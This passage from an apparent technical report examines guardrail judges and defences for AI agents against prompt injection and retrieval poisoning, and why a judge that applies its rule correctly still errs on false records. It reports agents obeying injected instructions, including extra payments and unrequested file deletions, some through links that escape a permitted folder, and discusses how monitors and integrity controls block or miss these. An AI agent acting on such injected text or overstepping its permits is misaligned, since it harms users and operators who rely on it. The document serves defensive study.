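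The figures in the second row appear in the paper's abstract. The researchers argue that it is fair to compare them with results from systems whose policies already cover the whole benchmark, but the last two rows are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle unfamiliar tasks. Performance drops in those rows mostly because Agent-Sentry blocks legitimate work.

With a tuned prompt, the judge alone did nearly as well as the full system, allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks on the researchers' own benchmark. Those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5% when the prompt was untuned. So the earlier checks seem mainly to make the system faster and less dependent on the judge's prompt. With the learned classifier, the judge handled only 3.1% of decisions, which cut the average delay from 2.4 seconds per run to less than a tenth of a second.

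The judge distinguishes a value in a document's ordinary content from one that a command introduces. Sequeira and colleagues call this "a structural heuristic rather than a formal guarantee". They acknowledge it won't reliably block a fake invoice that looks just like a real one but has the attacker's account number.

Agent-Sentry can also record the wrong origin for a value, because it relies on the agent's language model to report where the value came from. In CaMeL, the interpreter assigns these labels instead. Agent-Sentry checks whether the value appears in the source the agent names and also searches the untrusted sources for it, but its researchers say this only reduces the problem. They also assume that retrieved data reaches the agent unaltered, so the system is not designed to handle a faulty program in the pipeline.

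### What a proof can cover

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proves properties that hold for every attack within a mathematical model of the system, whereas benchmark percentages depend on the attacks in the benchmark. Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, verified the results.

The method compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same controls, and both read untrusted text as data, but the reference never obeys it. The real agent has "relative integrity" if an attacker can't make it do anything that the reference couldn't also do. More precisely, if an attacker can change what happens in a run r, the reference must have a run r′ with

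events(r′) = events(r)

Here "events" means the trusted inputs and the agent's actions, in order. The reference may read different untrusted text in r′.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to make an extra payment to Mallory and the agent obeys, the agent fails the test because the reference never pays twice. If the instruction instead changes the payee to Mallory, the agent passes because the reference would have made the same payment if the invoice had listed Mallory as the payee. The property therefore rules out extra actions but permits a payment based on a false invoice.

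When the agent first reads untrusted content, a control called a fence switches off every tool that an injected instruction could call. One theorem guarantees relative integrity for every plan, however the model behaves, if no trusted input switches those tools back on during the session. But the fence also stops the agent from paying a legitimate bill. A list of known payees is less disruptive because it allows that bill while stopping payments to other accounts, but it wouldn't stop a second payment to a listed company.

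Dongol also models the design that pairs a privileged model with a quarantined one. In an example without labels, an injection makes the quarantined model copy the user's private notes into an answer, which the agent then sends. Labels that block answers based on secrets prevent the leak, but they also block the legitimate reply. These results apply to small model agents, not to the CaMeL software.

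The proofs assume that the system fixes its plan before reading untrusted content, and that the plan, the controls and the user's inputs are trustworthy. In the main model, each instruction the agent obeys leads to a single tool call. The proofs don't cover mistakes in the plan, refusals to provide the service, or information leaked through timing.

The paper applies the same method to enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that the host computer can't read or change. A partitioned enclave has some of its functions outside that area, where the host controls what they return. In one example, an enclave stores four keys with the values 1 to 4, and an outside function returns a suggested location for each key. If the enclave uses the suggested location without checking it, the host can make the enclave return the value 1 for a key whose value is 3. The enclave always returns the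 right value if it checks the suggested location and does its own search when the key isn't there.

That check works because the enclave has its own copy of the table. A refund judge has no protected copy of the delivery date to compare with the courier's reply.

### Write access and signatures

An operator can also control the document collection and the links that carry data to the judge. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* is a guidance page on connections between the model, the retriever and the tools. It credits its principles to a software consultancy. They include verifying each component's identity, limiting what each component may do, detecting whether data was changed in transit and logging who did what. Components inside the company's own network are not trusted automatically. RAND lists suitable products but reports no tests of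 how many attacks these measures stop.

Permission limits on the collection allow only certain people or programs to add documents. The shop could let only its support staff publish refund pages, and it could keep forum posts in a separate collection. This would block the simplest form of corpus poisoning. It wouldn't stop someone with a stolen staff account, or an employee who copies a false claim in good faith. It also can't control who writes on the open web.

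Digital signatures let a receiver detect changes made to a document after it was signed. The sender computes a hash of the document and signs the hash with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. For example, if a courier signs a delivery record and a program in the pipeline later changes the delivery date, the check fails. A valid signature shows who signed the document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. A delivery date that was already wrong when the courier signed the record still passes.

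A valid signature also doesn't show that a document is current. Dongol describes a device that issues one-time passwords and stores its counter outside its protected area. Encryption and authentication prevent the host from forging a counter, but the host can supply an old one, and the device then issues the same password twice. Keeping the counter's version number in memory that the host can't roll back prevents this. Similarly, a judge could accept a returns policy that the shop signed and later replaced, unless it checks a trusted record of the latest version.

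### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a false document gets through anyway, the operator needs to find it. A log of which passages the judge read for each verdict narrows the search from the whole collection to a few documents. If the judge read the same help page for many wrong refunds, that page is the first one to check.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) briefly describe RAGForensics, a system for examining such passages. It retrieves candidates in rounds and uses a language model to judge and filter them. They point out that the system offers no guarantee. The language model may also accept the false document as true, as the fact-checking models often did.

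Tracing starts only after someone notices a wrong answer, which may take a long time because poisoning usually doesn't affect answers to other questions. Deleting the poisoned document doesn't recover money the shop has already paid out or erase a copy of the claim from an agent's memory.

### Outvoting a fixed number of false passages

Another approach is to assume that a few retrieved passages may be false and limit their combined influence. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have a language model answer the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, then combine the answers. A false passage can therefore affect only the answer from its own group.

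The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about a shop's return period, and at most two can be false. Two false passages could push the two lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the results, so only the top eight are sure to remain. Their winning answer is safe if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of false passages

| Votes from the eight genuine passages | Lead | Result if two false passages vote for 60 days | Guaranteed? |
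|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for 30 days, 1 for 60 days, 1 without an answer | 5 | 30 days wins, 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 4 for 30 days, 3 for 60 days, 1 without an answer | 1 | 60 days wins, 5 to 4 | No |

The guarantee holds whatever the false passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. The rule may also explain why passage-by-passage voting backfired in the ADMIT fact-checking tests, where the true verdict probably led by too few votes.

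Answers in free text are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. For these, Xiang and colleagues count keywords and have the model write a final answer from the frequent ones. Without an attack, their system correctly answered 71% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, and an ordinary RAG system answered 69%. They could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions, compared with none for the ordinary system.

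Most of these tests assumed one false passage among ten, and the language models date from 2023 or earlier. The guarantee disappears quickly as the number of false passages rises. PoisonedRAG added five texts per question. If ten passages were retrieved, only five would be sure to be genuine, and even a unanimous vote among them would lead by at most five, which the five false passages could match. The calculation also starts from passages known to be genuine, so it measures robustness on a test collection, and an operator can't use it to check whether a live answer is safe.

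Answering separately from each group takes extra computing. Tan and colleagues avoid this by combining the passages before the language model reads them. Their system forms combinations of n passages from the K it retrieved and represents each combination as a list of numbers. It selects the combination that is closest to more than half of the others. The method needs most combinations to be free of false passages. If up to ε passages are false, this means

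C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten passages in pairs, there are 45 combinations. Two false passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21.

With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, this system answered 71% of MS-MARCO questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. Its mathematical guarantee limits how far poisoned passages can shift the combined numbers that go to the language model, but it doesn't ensure that the answer stays the same. The limit is also loose when the genuine passages differ widely.

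Both methods, like the GLAD filter, rely on genuine passages outweighing false ones, though GLAD offers no guarantee. They also treat passages as separate evidence even when several repeat the same mistaken source. If ten help pages copied an outdated return period, the vote would be unanimous and wrong. The refund judge could hold such a vote on the return period, which several pages may mention, but not on the delivery date.

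## Why enforcing a policy does not make the data true

A refund judge that reads a wrong delivery date can apply the 30-day rule correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. In some of the earlier cases, a judge or similar model failed to apply its rule, and those failures need different remedies.

### The cases compared

The table sorts the main cases by cause. Several of the studies tested question-answering models, fact-checkers or agents instead of guardrail judges. In those studies, the "rule" is the model's task, such as answering from the retrieved texts.

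| Case | Who could write to the context | What was wrong with it | Did the model misapply its rule? | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG's questions | Anyone able to add texts to the collection | False evidence | Mostly not, since it answered from the texts it received | Limits on who can add documents |
| ADMIT's fact-checks | Anyone able to add passages to the collection | False evidence | Partly, since it sometimes had genuine passages and gave them too little weight | Checks on who published a passage and when |
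| Wikipedia passages around harmful queries | Wikipedia's editors, with no hostile aim | Distraction | Yes, when a harmful query became "safe" | Showing an input judge only the query |
| The military-glasses advertisement | The advertiser | Instructions and a false claim | Yes, if it obeyed (there is no confirmed case) | Resistance to instructions, and the platform's own record of earlier checks |
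| Security logs | Anyone who could send traffic to the company | False claims of authority and imitation notes | Yes, since the entry still recorded the attack | Separating outsiders' text from other fields, which helps only partly |
| False diagnoses in IT operations | Anyone using the public interface | False evidence with a recommendation | Mostly not, since the diagnosis was plausible | Replacing outsiders' text with neutral labels |
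| ToxicBench's tool results | A program between the tool and the agent | Altered data | No | Comparing the result with the original table |
| The courier's wrong date | The courier | False evidence | No | A record from a separate source, such as a delivery photograph |

Even a judge that perfectly resisted hidden instructions and distraction would accept the courier's wrong date. Correcting the courier's record would fix that error, but it wouldn't stop a judge from overlooking a harmful query among five Wikipedia passages.

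Some cases are hard to classify. A reviewer might ignore the commands in the glasses advertisement but believe its claim that it has already passed checks. If the platform's policy excludes advertisers' statements about earlier checks, the reviewer has misapplied the policy. If the policy doesn't mention such statements, the reviewer may have followed it correctly and still reached the wrong verdict. An operator can therefore prevent some of these errors by stating in the policy which sources count as evidence, but only if a better source exists.

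### The argument in four steps

1. A verdict depends on a rule and on the facts presented to the judge.
2. Enforcing the rule means checking the presented facts against it.
3. That check doesn't compare the presented facts with the world.
4. A judge can therefore apply its rule perfectly and still approve something the rule should have stopped.

In symbols, let R be the rule, F the facts in the judge's context and W the facts as they really are. A judge that applies the rule correctly returns R(F), but the right decision is R(W). The two agree only when

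R(F) = R(W)

The judge can reach the right decision even when the record is slightly wrong. If the headphones arrived 12 days ago and the record shows 10, the customer is within the 30-day limit either way. But if they arrived 45 days ago, the same record leads the judge to approve a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

The shop could change the rule to allow a refund only if the delivery date is true. The judge would then need evidence of the date, and that evidence would also be part of its context. A rule that required the courier's record to agree with a delivery photograph would be more useful. It would catch many false dates, but it would still compare one record with another, and somebody or something has to observe the parcel at some point.

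A judge can also reject a false claim using knowledge from its training, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with false claims about well-known software. This is an exception to the third step, but it doesn't come from enforcing the rule, and it doesn't help with claims about one customer's parcel, which training doesn't cover.

HOL's *RAG and knowledge-base poisoning* describes the vendor's own guard, which checks consequential actions against policy even when retrieved text has influenced them. According to the same document, the guard does not verify that retrieved knowledge is true.

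### How injection differs

When a judge follows an instruction hidden in a help page, it no longer returns R(F). The facts in its context may all be accurate, including a customer record that shows a delivery 45 days ago, but the judge approves the refund because the page contains an instruction to approve it. Distraction has the same result without an attacker. The judge's verdict changes to "safe" even though the harmful query is still in its context.

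An operator can often tell the two problems apart by giving the same context to a careful person who believes all the records but follows only the instructions in the policy. The problem is in the data if this person also approves the refund, and in the judge if they refuse.

The difference also affects how operators test judges. Testers usually write a case, work out the right verdict from the facts in it, and compare the judge's verdict with theirs. This comparison measures how often the judge returns R(F), but it can't detect false records because the testers treat the facts in the case as true. Shang and colleagues made this choice explicit by assuming that an attacker couldn't alter the system state their judge reads.

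### A thousand refund requests

The two kinds of error can combine. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests, and 30 of them rest on false records that lead to the wrong decision when the rule is applied correctly. The judge applies the rule correctly 98% of the time.

The judge misapplies the rule to about 19 of the 970 requests with accurate records, and those decisions are wrong. It applies the rule correctly to about 29 of the 30 requests with false records, but those decisions are also wrong because the records are false. In the remaining case or so, it misapplies the rule to a false record and reaches the right decision by accident.

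| Judge applies the rule correctly | False records | Wrong decisions on accurate records | Wrong decisions on false records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | 30 | 19.4 | 29.4 | about 49 |
| Always | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 98% of the time | 15 | 19.7 | 14.7 | about 34 |

Even a perfect judge would make 30 wrong decisions, and a better model or clearer policy cannot reduce that number. With the imperfect judge, halving the number of false records brings the total almost that low. Halving the judge's own errors instead, so that it applies the rule correctly 99% of the time, leaves about 39 wrong decisions.

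If e is the share of cases in which the judge misapplies the rule and p is the share with false records, then

share of wrong decisions = e(1 − p) + p(1 − e) = e + p − 2ep

When both error shares are small, they add up, so the larger one deserves attention first. A shop whose judge applied the rule correctly only 80% of the time would make about 218 wrong decisions in 1,000, nearly all of them from the judge. Several of the guardrails described earlier miss far more than 2% of harmful text, so cleaner data would not be the first priority for everyone.

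The ordinary test would score the perfect judge at 100%, although 3% of its decisions are wrong. The formula also treats all wrong decisions as equally costly and assumes that false records are as easy to judge as accurate ones. An attacker who falsifies records would probably choose expensive goods, so the 30 errors could cost the shop more than the other 19.

### Biba's integrity levels

Computer scientists faced this problem decades before language models. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) sets out the Biba model, named after its author. The model controls who can change information that others rely on, whereas earlier military models controlled who could read secret information. One of the paper's examples is a database of transport routes, which many people may read but where a false entry could disrupt military supplies in an emergency.

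In the model, every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, il, which for data depends on how much damage sabotage could do. Under the strictest policy, a program s faces two main limits on its use of data o:

s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)

s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

A program therefore can't read anything less trustworthy than itself or change anything more trustworthy than itself. Together, these limits stop information moving from a lower level of trust to a higher one, even through a long chain of programs.

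Suppose the shop gives forum posts a low level and payments a high one. A judge that approves payments needs a high level, so it can't read the posts. The judge also needs delivery dates, so the shop gives the courier's records a high level. If a date in those records is wrong, the judge may approve the payment because of it, without anyone breaking either limit. The model enforces the levels that people assign, and MITRE notes that its protection is only as good as those assignments. MITRE also defines integrity as keeping to a fixed code of behaviour, whatever the quality of the code.

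The 1977 report describes two looser policies as well. All three resemble designs that developers now use for AI agents:

| Policy | When a program meets data below its level | Similar design for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | It can't read the data | Chrome's critic, which reads no unfiltered web content |
| Low-water mark | It can read the data, but its own level drops | FIDES, which counts everything an agent does after reading untrusted text as untrusted |
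| Ring | It can read the data and has to validate it | A judge that reads the full transcript |

MITRE found the low-water mark policy awkward in practice. A program that reads one low-integrity item can lose the right to change things it needs to change, and only a restart restores that right. FIDES had a similar problem in banking tasks, where reading one untrusted file blocked a payment the user wanted.

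### Clark and Wilson's rules for business data

In a 1987 paper, David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses needed a different model because their main concern was fraud and error rather than secrecy. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper with comments from specialists who met to examine it.

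Four of the model's nine rules are enforcement rules, which the computer applies by itself. It lets only approved programs change protected data, lets each user run only the programs assigned to them, and confirms every user's identity. It also lets only the people who approve programs change these permissions, and stops them from running the programs they approve.

The other five are certification rules, so people have to vouch that a periodic check confirms the data is valid, that every approved program keeps valid data valid, and that no one person controls a whole transaction. They must also vouch that a log records every change, and that programs either convert outside input into valid data or reject it.

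These rules support a proof by induction. If the data is valid at the start and every approved program keeps it valid, it will still be valid after any number of changes. But a program that accepts a delivery date can usually check only that the date is in the right format and isn't in the future. If the courier types 24 March instead of 3 March, the program accepts it.

Clark and Wilson called agreement between a record and the thing it describes "external consistency". They wrote that "computers cannot verify external consistency directly", because computers don't normally have sensors that observe the world. In their example, a company lets one employee order goods, record the delivery and invoice, and authorize the payment. That employee can pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrive, and the books will still balance.

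Clark and Wilson's remedy is to give each step to a different person, so that people would have to conspire to create a false record. One of the workshop's groups added that the periodic check should both balance the books and count the goods in the storeroom. Clark and Wilson agreed in their reply that the check has to include the outside world, although they found this hard to express in a formal model. They also thought the model worked best where there was something outside to check the data against, which a weather forecast doesn't have until the day arrives.

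The same group discussed whether some ways of dividing work provide stronger checks than others. Having two people type in the same data is a weak check, because both may copy the same mistake from the same form. It is a stronger check when two people reach the same result by different methods. The group didn't settle the question, but the ToxicBench experiments support the distinction. Agents nearly always recovered when they received fresh evidence, but checking an altered result against the same corrupted source didn't help them.

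For the refund judge, the equivalent of counting the stock would be to compare the delivery dates in a random sample of past requests with photographs from the doorstep. This would also let the shop estimate p, the share of false records, which it can't learn from the judge's test scores. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If three of 100 records were false, the true share could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

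The workshop's auditing group also suggested that confidence in a record should fall as time passes since someone last verified it. A system could easily support this by storing the date of the last check with each record. A judge could then treat a delivery date that someone confirmed yesterday differently from one that nobody has ever checked.

### Access decisions that depend on attributes

Modern access control depends explicitly on outside facts. In attribute-based access control, software allows or denies a request based on attributes, which are facts about the person, the item requested and the circumstances. A hospital might let a user open a record if the user's role is "nurse", the patient is on the nurse's ward and the nurse is on shift. If the personnel system still lists someone who left last month as a nurse on that ward, the software may open the record for that person even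 though the rule is correct.

Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019), in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, a guide for US federal agencies, point out that virtually all authorization systems depend on attributes. They treat the quality of the attributes as a separate task from writing the policy, and three of their five headings correspond to ways in which a delivery date can go wrong:

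| Heading in the guide | What it covers | How the delivery date could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Veracity | Whether the attribute is correct and comes from a trustworthy process | The courier scans the parcel on the wrong day |
| Security | Whether anyone could change the attribute in storage or in transit | A program between the courier and the shop changes the date |
| Readiness | Whether the attribute is up to date | The shop reads an old copy from before the courier corrected the date |

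The other two headings cover planning and day-to-day management. A digital signature helps with security, and with readiness if it includes a trusted timestamp, but it does not help with veracity.

Hu and colleagues leave each organization to set a standard of quality for attributes that suits its needs, rather than offering a universal one. This seems sensible for guardrail judges too. A shop may accept a few wrong delivery dates on cheap headphones, but a hospital needs a stricter standard for records of patients' allergies.

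### Instruction, data-flow and judgment integrity

A recent proposal applies the idea of integrity to AI agents. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code, and a secure agent should likewise do what the user meant. They divide this into four properties:

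| Property | What it requires | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from the user | An agent asked to summarize an email forwards files because the email told it to |
| Data-flow integrity | Data goes only where its origin allows | Passwords from a settings file end up in a report to a colleague |
| Judgment integrity | Untrusted text doesn't distort the agent's reasoning | A paper's praise of itself earns it a better review |
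| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what its description promises | An image generator secretly copies the user's keys |

Separating these properties is useful because a defence can provide one without another. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction and data-flow integrity but not the other two. None of the 11 defences they assess fully enforces judgment integrity, and only five partly address it. They based these ratings on reading the designs and did not test the defences.

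Judgment integrity comes closest to the problem of false evidence. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on a request q after it reads untrusted data d, and let δ be extra material that someone adds to the data. The property requires

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every addition that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Self-praise in a paper is irrelevant in this sense, because it doesn't make the research any better. She and colleagues set a similar requirement for harmless documents around a query.

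The definition is less clear about a false delivery date. If the correct reasoner has only the courier's record, the false date changes the reasoner's answer, so the date is relevant and the property lets the judge rely on it. If the reasoner knows when the parcel really arrived, the false date is irrelevant and the judge has to ignore it, but a judge with no second source can't know that it should. On either reading, the shop still has to find out the real date.

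The other properties don't ensure that the date is true either. The refund follows from the customer's request, the date goes where the shop allows, and the tracking service reports what the courier entered. Despite its name, data-flow integrity concerns where data may travel, not whether the data is true.

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent with all four properties has no unprotected step. That may be true for attacks that turn the agent away from what the user wanted, but the agent can still make wrong decisions if its data is wrong, just as a correctly compiled payroll program pays the wrong amount when someone enters the wrong hours. Qu and colleagues describe the four properties as an ideal that no current system meets, and they consider judgment integrity the least developed.

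### Would strict limits on actions contain the harm?

An operator might accept all of this and still think it matters little. If the refund agent can pay no more than $200 per request, and only to the original card, then 30 false records can cost the shop at most $6,000. The limit works even if the shop never discovers which records are false. On this view, operators should spend less effort checking data and more restricting what agents can do.

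This is a strong objection, and a recent experiment supports part of it. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor that runs outside the model as ordinary software. Three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) acted as agents that could delete files in a sandbox. The monitor checked a cryptographic tag on each stored record before the model could read it, and allowed a deletion only if the system had issued a permit for that folder. Leong revised the August paper in October to correct the interpretation of its headline results and asked readers not to cite the first version for them, so the figures here come from the revision.

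In 750 trials, the record was forged, altered, out of date, already used or missing its tag, and the monitor rejected every such record before any model read it. In other trials, a record with a valid tag asked for deletions that the user hadn't requested. The models attempted 83 deletions outside the permitted folder, and the monitor blocked them all. Leong describes this as a test of whether the checks work as designed, not of how well they would resist a determined attacker.

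The monitor did much worse when the unwanted request stayed within the permit. In 42 trials, a genuine source with a valid tag passed on a request to delete files inside the permitted folder, and the agent deleted files in 31 of them (74%). When the user wanted a deletion, the agent carried it out in 120 of 150 trials (80%). The monitor allowed both because the two calls did not differ in anything it checked. With a higher limit on the length of the models' output, the figures rose to 36 of 42 for unwanted deletions and 144 of 150 for wanted ones.

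These 42 trials used misleading requests rather than false facts, so they directly test only injection through a trusted source. The result should also apply to false evidence, because the monitor checks the permit and the folder but not the agent's reasons. Its decision would be the same whether a command or a false report led to the deletion.

The limits kept the damage inside one folder, as the objection predicts. How much they protect depends on how narrow the operator can make them. Losing a folder of temporary files is a small loss, but an agent that handles refunds has to be able to pay them. In a separate test by Leong, the strictest settings cut successful attacks from 18.5% to zero, but they also blocked every legitimate request for a sensitive action that came from a user or a tool.

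Limits on actions can also depend on facts. Of the 83 blocked deletions, 34 used a link, a file that looks as if it is in one folder but leads to another. A check that read only the file's written location would have approved all 34, since each location appeared to be inside the permitted folder. It would have applied its rule correctly to a misleading description, as the refund judge does with a false date. The monitor blocked these attempts because it also followed each link to see where it led, which it could do because the files were on the same computer. A limit such as "only to the original card" likewise depends on the shop's record of which card that was.

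Finally, a limit on actions doesn't prevent harm caused by a failure to act. A model that labels an attack as harmless takes no action that a monitor could block, and the attack continues. False records can also make the refund judge turn down customers who are owed money. The $200 limit caps the shop's loss on each false approval but doesn't help those customers.
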